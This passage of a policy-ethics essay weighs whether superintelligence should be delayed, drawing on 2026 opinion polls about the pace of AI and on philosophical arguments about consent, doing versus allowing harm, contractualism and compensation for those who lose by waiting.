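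Trust in government may matter more than income. Poushter and colleagues found that 89 per cent of Indians and 74 per cent of Indonesians trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. Only 22 per cent of Greeks do, and nearly half of Greeks are mainly concerned about AI. But people who like AI may trust their governments to regulate it because they think it needs little regulation.

### The pace of development, and age

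People can worry about AI without wanting it to slow down, so questions about pace are more relevant to the dispute over waiting than questions about worry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pew asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 people a similar question online in March. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked it for the Economist in early May, and YouGov (2026) asked again about three weeks later.

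| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | None |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |

The drop between the two YouGov polls may be due more to the questionnaire than to a change in public opinion. Everyone in the first poll picked one of the three answers, while about one person in eight in the second did not. The first poll covered 1,549 adult citizens and had a reported margin of error of 3.5 points (Economist/YouGov, 2026), so chance could also account for some of the drop.

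Hardly anyone in these polls thinks AI is moving too slowly. People of 65 and over make up nearly a quarter of American adults, so even if all of the 2 per cent who think so were in that age group, about nine in ten people of that age would still not be asking for faster progress. In the first YouGov poll, 79 per cent of them said AI was moving too fast, the highest share of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the second, 28 per cent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of those 45 and over.

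Older people are warier in most other countries too. Poushter and colleagues found that people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where 59 per cent of the older group and 18 per cent of the younger were mainly concerned.

However, young Americans are more pessimistic than older ones about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 37 per cent expected a negative effect on them personally, compared with 37 and 28 per cent of people aged 50 and over. Much of this pessimism is probably about work. In the first YouGov poll, 60 per cent of those under 30 were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial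 Intelligence* (2026) also found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. A 25-year-old has to earn a living for another forty years, whereas a retired 85-year-old has no job to lose to AI and may not expect to live through most of the next 20 years.

Younger people are gloomier on some measures but generally more optimistic about AI. When Blue Rose Research asked people whether they were generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, 47 per cent of those under 35 were optimistic, against 41 per cent of those over 65. Older Americans tend to dislike the speed of AI development, while younger ones tend to fear what AI will do to their careers. Neither group resembles the old person Bostrom describes, who is impatient to have the technology before she dies.

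Surveying sick people would be a better test than surveying old people, since many 70-year-olds are healthy and some 45-year-olds are dying. Pew's American report has chapters on age, gender and race but none on health. Indirect evidence suggests that people view AI more favorably in medicine than elsewhere. Quinnipiac University found Americans divided over AI's impact on health care, but more of them saw harm than good in its impact on their daily lives and education. A fifth of American adults told Pew they use chatbots for medical advice. Someone with a serious illness might want new drugs quickly and everything else slowly, but she couldn't express that by answering a single question about pace.

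### Poorer people within a country

Differences within countries count against the idea that waiting appeals mainly to the comfortable. In about half of the 25 countries surveyed, people with less education were more likely than others to be mainly concerned about AI, according to a chapter of Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. In the United States, 56 per cent of people with household incomes under $50,000 worried about AI taking their jobs, compared with 47 per cent of people with higher incomes, Tech Newsday reports. A family without savings has good reason to fear a few years of upheaval, even if everyone would be richer afterwards.

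In the Blue Rose poll, 47 per cent of Black Americans were optimistic about AI and 33 per cent were pessimistic. Hispanic Americans gave similar answers, while white Americans were evenly split whether or not they had a degree. Black and Hispanic households have lower incomes on average than white ones, so this result fits the prediction that worse-off people should be keener. But people can be optimistic about AI without wanting it to move faster. Across the whole sample, 44 per cent were optimistic and only 2 per cent thought AI was moving too slowly.

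None of the questions about pace mentions anything people would lose by slowing down. People get a different impression when a question mentions a benefit. Ipsos (2026) reports that in a 21-country survey for Google, people preferred advances made through AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google has an interest in that result, and people were weighing progress against jobs in affected industries, a much smaller concern than a risk to everyone's life. Still, a patient waiting for a treatment faces a trade-off, and the question "too fast or too slow?" doesn't include one.

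### Why people's answers differ from their interests

In a footnote, Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match the interests he calculates, and he gives several reasons. People may disagree with him about how dangerous superintelligence is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about relatives or future generations, misjudge their own interests, or say what they think sounds respectable.

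The difference in beliefs probably explains the most. Bostrom's old person is impatient because she expects a successful launch to make her young again. Pollsters ask about AI in general, which most people know as chatbots and search summaries. Suppose a woman with ten years left expects no medical benefit from AI and thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Given those beliefs, a launch today would shorten her life expectancy by six months. She would be right to want a delay for purely selfish reasons, and so would her grandson. These polls don't show what she would say if she believed in rejuvenation. A pollster could find out by describing the possible treatments and the risk, and asking how many years people would wait.

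Family affection would also affect what a poll showed, though Bostrom thinks it roughly cancels out across a population. The old would ask for a later launch than their own interests suggest, for their grandchildren's sake, and the young would ask for an earlier one, for their parents' sake, which would narrow the gap between them. Affection alone would make the old the more cautious group only if they cared more about their grandchildren's prospects than their own.

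One critic of Bostrom's paper told him that people also want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He added that most devices are already a mystery to their users, and that even experts lack a complete theory of physics. This is a fair reply about understanding how things work, but it is less reassuring to someone who has learned how her bank, her doctor and her town hall operate and doesn't want to learn it all again at 80. She objects to the rate of change, which she would call "too fast".

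The two also disagreed about whether people care about humanity's future. The critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and thought practically any politician would call the end of humanity a catastrophe even if everyone now alive died happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave large debts to later generations. Both can be right, because someone may care much less about the future than the present and still be horrified by extinction.

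*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert et al., 2019) found that people asked without any background did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. Many more did when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future. If a sentence of background can change answers that much, people's first reactions to a question about AI may not be settled views either.

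Distrust gives people a more practical reason for caution. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Someone who expects AI's owners to keep the benefits has less to gain from an early launch, and so has a selfish reason to wait longer. Bostrom himself notes that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, and members of the public who suspect this aren't misunderstanding their own interests.

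The majorities who say "too fast" do not necessarily support a long reflection. Their worries, as far as the polls identify them, are mostly practical. In Pew's February survey, for example, 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The question about pace doesn't specify what the extra time would be for, so the answers don't distinguish people who want safer systems from those who want to keep their jobs or those who want humanity to think harder about what is good. Nor do they show whether respondents would slow research or only the spread of AI into offices and schools. Even a clear majority for one of these would not settle whether that majority may decide for everybody else.

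### The appeals of 2026

The people who called publicly for a slower pace in 2026 said they wanted the time to make AI safe. In July, employees in the AI industry issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for gaining "an extra year or two" in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Checking whether a system is dangerous doesn't settle what people should do with a safe one.

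Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, the news site ETV Bharat reported. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

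The best-known people on both sides are rich, so wealth doesn't explain which side they took. Commercial position might explain some of it, since a leading company can gain from an agreement that keeps its rivals behind, and a trailing one can gain from refusing it. If so, the public has some reason to discount both Amodei's alarm and Zuckerberg's confidence. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and the employees who want their own industry to slow down could presumably lose money if it did.

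Whether people with the least time left would benefit from a delay of a year or two depends on how much safer it made the launch. A person expected to live ten more years has about an 18 per cent chance of dying within two years. If a launch today had a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and success would bring the very long life that Bostrom expects, she would gain from a two-year delay only if it cut the risk to about 2 per cent. If the risk today were 50 per cent, cutting it to 39 per cent would be enough. In either case, a healthy 20-year-old would gain from a cut of a fraction of a percentage point, because she is almost certain to survive the delay.

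## Whether some may impose the wait on others

Someone who is almost certain to survive a delay risks little by asking for one. The harshest objection to waiting is that secure people gain moral certainty by sacrificing years of other people's lives. A 45-year-old philosopher with a pension and a good hospital nearby wants to be surer about population ethics before anyone uses superintelligence. He gets to act with a clear conscience, and a retired bus driver with heart failure dies because of the wait. Nobody asked her, she won't live to see the wiser world, and nobody can compensate her.

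The same reasoning appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast episode from a campaign group. If superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who slowed it down would be "essentially letting people die". The guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, thinks superintelligence won't cure cancer, in which case nobody loses a cure by waiting. But most people who fear superintelligence fear it because they expect it to be extremely capable, so they can't easily assume it would be useless at medicine.

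The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *The costs of caution* (2023), wants to slow AI development even though it could save many lives, because humanity could not recover from some of the possible catastrophes. Medicine has tens of thousands of top researchers, and she thinks AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such systems arriving. Her grandparents are in their nineties, and faster AI may be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She objects when people ask why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys, since that ignores the people who could die because of a delay.

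Other people with a lot to lose agree with her. A reader of Piper's essay says he thought about the question while his wife was dying, and he still favours caution. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), a 35-year-old woman with a dangerous mutation, who had just had her ovaries removed, hopes for delays to the AI that might cure her. So the charge is wrong about who wants to wait, as the polls also suggest. But a patient who accepts the loss for herself doesn't accept it on behalf of other patients. Piper and the widower were also worried about catastrophe, and neither offered to give up years so that humanity could settle its values.

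### Harming people or failing to help them

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let her die, even if the result is the same. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A man who pushes a child into a pond does something worse than a man who walks past a drowning child, though both act wrongly. People who delay superintelligence need a good reason if they are only failing to save the sick, and a much better one if they are harming them.

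Some supporters of AI regulation say that disease kills the patient, and that slowing research only fails to save her. People sue a factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure, or an agency that turned down her grant. Opponents of regulation reply that a man who holds a surgeon at gunpoint until the patient dies has harmed the patient, and they think a government that forbids companies to develop cures harms patients in the same way.

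The supporters accept the case of the gunman but deny that force explains it. A surgeon who stops halfway through an operation and lets the patient die also harms her, though nobody forces him to. And someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but not the patients her later discoveries might have saved. On their view, a patient has a claim against a surgeon who has already cut her open, but no one has a claim to a discovery that hasn't been made.

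It also seems to matter whether the person who withdraws help was the one providing it. In a 1993 article on withdrawing aid, the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a firefighter who puts a net under a man falling from a burning building. If the firefighter moves the net to save two other people, he lets the man die. If the man's enemy drags it away, the enemy kills him. A laboratory that holds back its own system is like the firefighter, while a government that stops the laboratory is interfering with someone else's help, as the enemy does. The government can't answer this just by saying that disease causes the deaths, because the enemy could likewise say that the fall killed the man. So declining to build is easier to defend than forbidding others to build.

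But the gunman has no good reason to stop the operation. Suppose the surgeon's equipment has a one-in-five chance of exploding and killing everyone in the hospital. A guard who stopped the surgeon would be protecting the other patients, and might do nothing wrong even if the patient on the table died. A ban on dangerous superintelligence is like what the guard did. Forbidding people to use a safe system until humanity has settled its values looks much more like what the gunman did, unless using the system would lock in something terrible.

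Bostrom describes three kinds of pause that interfere with other people to different degrees. A developer with a lead over its rivals could use that lead to take extra precautions. This would force nobody else to pause, and the developer's pause would end when a rival caught up. A government could impose a moratorium, or states could agree on a worldwide prohibition. If states strictly enforced the prohibition, nobody could continue the work anywhere.

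The voluntary pause is the easiest to justify and takes the least from patients, because Bostrom thinks leading developers are currently only a few months ahead. Someone with a life expectancy of ten years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within three months, compared with 39 per cent within five years. But three months may be too short to make the system much safer.

Interfering with help is harder to justify once it is under way. A woman whose tumour is shrinking in a trial of an AI-designed drug is in much the same position as a patient already on the operating table. A rule that held back only new AI systems would not interrupt her treatment.

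### Consent to the risk and consent to the delay

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

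Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström doubts that the same rule can simply be applied to technology. Nobody could build anything that affected many people if everyone had a veto. Without a veto, individuals couldn't opt out, so it would be wrong to call it informed consent, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks it would be paternalistic to tell people who reject the gamble that they misunderstand their own preferences.

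People would need to know which risks they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The same problem arises with delays, since someone who votes for a one-year pause hasn't agreed to twenty renewals.

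A worldwide delay also affects everyone, and takes years of life from people who would refuse it. If a launch needs a solid majority, it seems that a prohibition should need one too. Häggström could answer that launching superintelligence would be the most momentous thing humanity has ever done, whereas doing nothing requires nobody's permission. That answer covers a laboratory that declines to build, but not states that close other people's laboratories, and Häggström wants fierce regulation followed by binding international agreements. He needs another argument for those measures, and he can draw one from his taxi example, in which a passenger who sees the driver about to jump the bridge may take the keys without holding a vote.

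Suppose the world voted, and 55 per cent wanted to launch while 45 per cent wanted to wait. If consent requires a solid majority of two thirds, neither side has it, and the outcome depends on the default. For a dangerous launch, the default should be to wait. Humanity can launch later but can't undo its own extinction, and we normally expect people to get permission before they expose others to serious danger. Waiting is just as irreversible for those who die in the meantime, but the survivors can still decide to launch.

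A comment on Piper's essay makes a similar point about a popular analogy, in which a plane has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Many people might accept that risk if the plane were going to a world without disease or poverty, but the commenter objects that everyone has to board, whatever they prefer. A ban also gives people no choice, because it keeps everyone on the ground, including someone whose only hope of treatment is at the destination.

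Once superintelligence is safe, there is much less reason to make people wait for it. A patient who takes a safe cure endangers nobody else, so the default should be to let people use the technology, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to justify it. Häggström adds that even a successful launch would wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society, and that this too requires democratic consent. Those effects give voters good reason to decide how firms and governments may use superintelligence, but little reason to keep a drug from someone who is dying.

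Majority consent would also do little to protect the dying. Only about 4 per cent of people die in any five-year period. Even if all of them knew they were going to die and voted against a delay, they could easily be outvoted.

### Comparing complaints one by one

Contractualists could protect such minorities because they compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. They use a rule from T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory's best-known version. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that, under this rule, it is unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So we may not kill one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

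But a delay doesn't burden everyone for certain, so contractualists have to decide how to count risks. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, discusses a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the choice between three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
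- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- The selective vaccine keeps 999,000 children healthy but fails for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name.

Frick takes the ex ante approach, judging complaints by each person's prospects beforehand. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death is better for each child than certain paralysis of a leg, so he prefers the risky vaccine to the paralysing one. With the risky vaccine, the doctors can tell every parent, including the bereaved, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. He rejects the selective vaccine because they couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 named children.

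Other contractualists judge by outcomes, which is the ex post approach. They choose the paralysing vaccine because some children will die if the doctors use the risky one, and those children will have a far stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes too, but Rüger reports that he has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

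The table applies Frick's approach to three people, showing how a five-year wait changes each person's chance of living to see a successful launch. In the third column, a launch today has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and five years of safety work halve that risk. In the last column, the launch is already safe, and the wait is for humanity to settle its values.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying | Waiting for safety | Waiting for values |
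|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 50% | −77 points | −97 points |
| Poor farmer | 1% | +6 points | −5 points |
| Healthy young professional | 0.07% | +10 points | −0.3 points |

Even when the wait is for safety, the patient has the strongest complaint. She loses 77 points by waiting, while the professional would lose 10 from an immediate launch. For strict contractualists, the number of healthy people makes no difference.

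More generally, suppose that launching today has a chance *p* of killing everyone, and that waiting would remove the danger entirely. Waiting deprives a patient who is sure to die during the wait of a 1 − *p* chance of survival, while it raises the chance of survival by *p* for someone who is sure to live through it. The patient has the stronger complaint whenever *p* is below one half, so a single patient could oblige eight billion people to accept a 49 per cent chance of death.

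Hardly anyone would accept that. Some philosophers avoid such results by adding up claims, but only those of roughly similar strength, so that no number of headaches outweighs a death but many substantial risks of death might. On this view, about eight people like the professional would outweigh the patient. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) discusses a similar conflict in public health between saving the people most at risk and saving the greater number. He finds that judging by prospects fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps can't fit all of them.

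The distinction between doing and allowing offers another way to defend imposing the wait. Endörfer notes that contractualists can object to the kind of conduct that a principle permits, as well as to its consequences. The professional can complain that a launch would expose her to a deadly danger that others had created. The patient can complain that others kept a possible rescuer from reaching her, which is a serious complaint but a weaker one when the rescuer would endanger everyone else.

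The patient has a much stronger case against waiting for humanity to settle its values, because a safe launch endangers nobody. To make up for the chance of dying before the launch, five years of reflection would have to make life after it about 0.3 per cent better for the professional, 5 per cent better for the farmer, and about 32 times as good for the patient. The farmer would also spend those five years without whatever growth or cheap medicine the launch would have brought him. The original charge fits the professional rather well, since she has the least to lose and many years in which to enjoy wiser institutions.

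If we judge by outcomes, even healthy people have strong complaints. The professional has about a one in 300 chance of dying during the wait. But among 100 million people like her, about 350,000 would die, and each would lose as much as the patient. None of them would have knowingly made this sacrifice, though we would have known from the start that hundreds of thousands of people would make it.

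Judging by outcomes is awkward for catastrophes, however. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if at least one person is nearly certain to suffer it. A launch, like the catastrophes in Curran's argument, kills either everybody or nobody. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, nobody is nearly certain to die, so the harm doesn't count as foreseeable and contractualists may discount it. This method gives a danger less weight because it threatens everyone at once, which makes it a poor guide to whether we should wait for safety.

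Rüger has a different objection to judging by prospects. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. He can shoot at one weak box and kill Zeta, the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25. Their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but the hostages will be disfigured, leaving each with a life 95 per cent as good. If you can see Zeta, contractualists agree that you should save her.

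Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If full health is worth 10 and death 0, each hostage can expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Judging by each hostage's prospects, you should let him shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that right.

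The same thing could happen during a wait. Suppose a new blood test could identify which apparently healthy people would die within five years. Before the results came, each person would have a tiny complaint against the delay. Afterwards, some would have overwhelming complaints, though the number of deaths would be the same. A government that judged the delay by each person's prospects could make its policy easier to defend by refusing to pay for the test. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighing complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. A woman with an undetected tumour would then presumably already have a strong complaint, which seems right.

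### Who would decide

The all-affected principle in political theory holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is usually hard to apply, because almost any decision affects somebody far away. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. It is easier to apply to superintelligence, because a failed launch could kill anyone and a worldwide ban would bind everyone. So the farmer should have a say in both decisions, although he can't vote in the countries where the leading companies work.

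Giving everyone one vote would still favour people who lose little by waiting. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. By the figures in the table, the patient would then have nearly eight votes on a wait for safety for each of the professional's. If one person in 25 were like the patient and the rest were like the professional, the votes for waiting would still win by about three to one. Outvoting the patient this way seems fairer than ignoring what she stands to lose. On a wait for values, her stake in survival would be nearly 300 times the professional's. But someone would have to measure these stakes, and every group would exaggerate its own.

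In practice a few people will probably decide, and none of them will be neutral. The heads of AI companies could become enormously rich and famous from a successful launch. Häggström says they can't claim not to know the risk, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. He suggests they carry on because they assume someone else would build the same system if they didn't, trust themselves more than their rivals, are confident of solving the safety problem in time, and respond to the market. These motives are a good reason not to let the companies judge their own systems, though they don't prove that a launch would be wrong.

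People who favour delay have a conflict of interest too, though it is easier to overlook. A healthy official who postpones a launch keeps her salary and avoids blame for a disaster, and philosophers would probably benefit from a period in which humanity valued philosophy above all. Developers who launch too early at least risk their own lives along with everyone else's, whereas an official who is likely to survive the wait doesn't share the danger to a patient who may die during it. However, a reckless developer could kill everyone, not only the people who would die during an unnecessary delay. The official's conflict of interest is therefore a greater worry once the launch is safe.

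Officials may also keep postponing the launch without meaning to. In footnote 20 of his paper, Bostrom describes someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. She gives extra weight to the discomfort she is about to feel. Ordinary discounting could explain her hesitation only if she valued things about 50 per cent less for each minute they lay in the future. When a launch date arrives, officials might likewise put it off, and do the same on each later date. This would add to the danger, mentioned earlier, that each new group of healthy decision-makers has its own reason to wait.

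A deciding body could reduce this danger by including people who are old, seriously ill or from poor countries. They shouldn't have full control, though, because some would have good selfish reasons to accept risks that would be terrible for children. It would also help if the delay ended automatically unless a large majority voted to renew it. But if the delay was for safety, the members would have to confirm that the system met an agreed standard before the delay could end. Otherwise a deadlocked committee could let a dangerous launch go ahead by default.

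### What people who impose a delay would owe

People who impose a delay should hold back as little as they can. Readers of Piper's essay debated whether regulators could slow dangerous general-purpose systems while leaving medical AI alone. One hoped this would keep people nearly as safe as a full delay without giving up much medical progress. Others answered that more powerful general systems would do much of the medical research, and that an AI skilled at designing viruses could be one of the most dangerous of all. Both answers are reasonable, so an exemption for medicine would save only some of the lost benefits, and regulators couldn't grant it to every medical project. But they could readily exempt a system that reads medical scans, and they should have to explain any exemption they refuse.

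A delay also has to work, and Bostrom lists many ways it could fail. Developers might move to less cooperative states or go underground. Governments might exempt national security, which would push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a halt, making progress afterwards more sudden and dangerous. In each case, patients would have given up years of life without making anyone safer. Whoever imposes the delay therefore owes them evidence that it is reducing the danger, and should end it if it isn't.

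Those who impose the wait on others also owe them a time limit. Someone expected to live ten more years has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a five-year delay, but only a 22 per cent chance if officials extend it twice, by five years each time. Bostrom thinks that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a finite period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He also considers rules that would allow a launch as soon as a system met safety standards, which might be better in theory, but he expects precise standards to be hard to write. A standard for when humanity has settled its values would be even harder to write, so a wait for that would have an even greater need for a fixed end date.

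Compensation is the most neglected of these obligations. Endörfer discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from flying, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured this way in their lifetime. About ten of them will probably be hurt. If we judge air travel by each person's prospects beforehand, it is easy to justify, because the risk to each is tiny.

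But if we judge by people's prospects beforehand, it is hard to explain why anyone should pay Jeb properly. If a lost arm calls for a million dollars, he was owed only about one dollar for the risk. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection, and argues that people should be compensated for the harm they actually suffer. Judging by outcomes explains this better. Without compensation, judging by outcomes would also forbid air travel, which is another reason to include compensation.

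Money could partly repay the debt to poor countries. In the earlier example of a country with an income of $1,000 a person, AI raised growth from 3 to 8 per cent. A year's delay would leave each person there about $50 poorer in the first year. For 700 million people, that comes to $35 billion, and more in later years as the lost growth compounds. Rich countries have recently given several times that amount in aid each year. The compensation should be added to existing aid, because relabelling money already in the aid budget would compensate nobody.

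Deaths are much harder to make up for. Suppose, as before, that a year's delay leads to 15 million more deaths in expectation, and that vaccines and bed nets can save a life for $5,000. Saving 15 million other lives would then cost $75 billion. But Piper estimates that about five million children a year die before the age of five, so even preventing all of those deaths would make up for only a third. And the people who lost by waiting, such as a woman dying of heart failure in Leeds, would mostly not be the ones who benefited.

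She would gain more from research into heart failure, earlier access to promising trials and good care at home. Governments could pay for these by taxing the companies and people who gained most from the delay, and they should start as soon as the delay does, because she may have only a year or two left. If ordinary research produced a treatment in time, she might survive the delay. If it didn't, the payments would have given her and her family some help and support, but they could not have made the delay fair to her.
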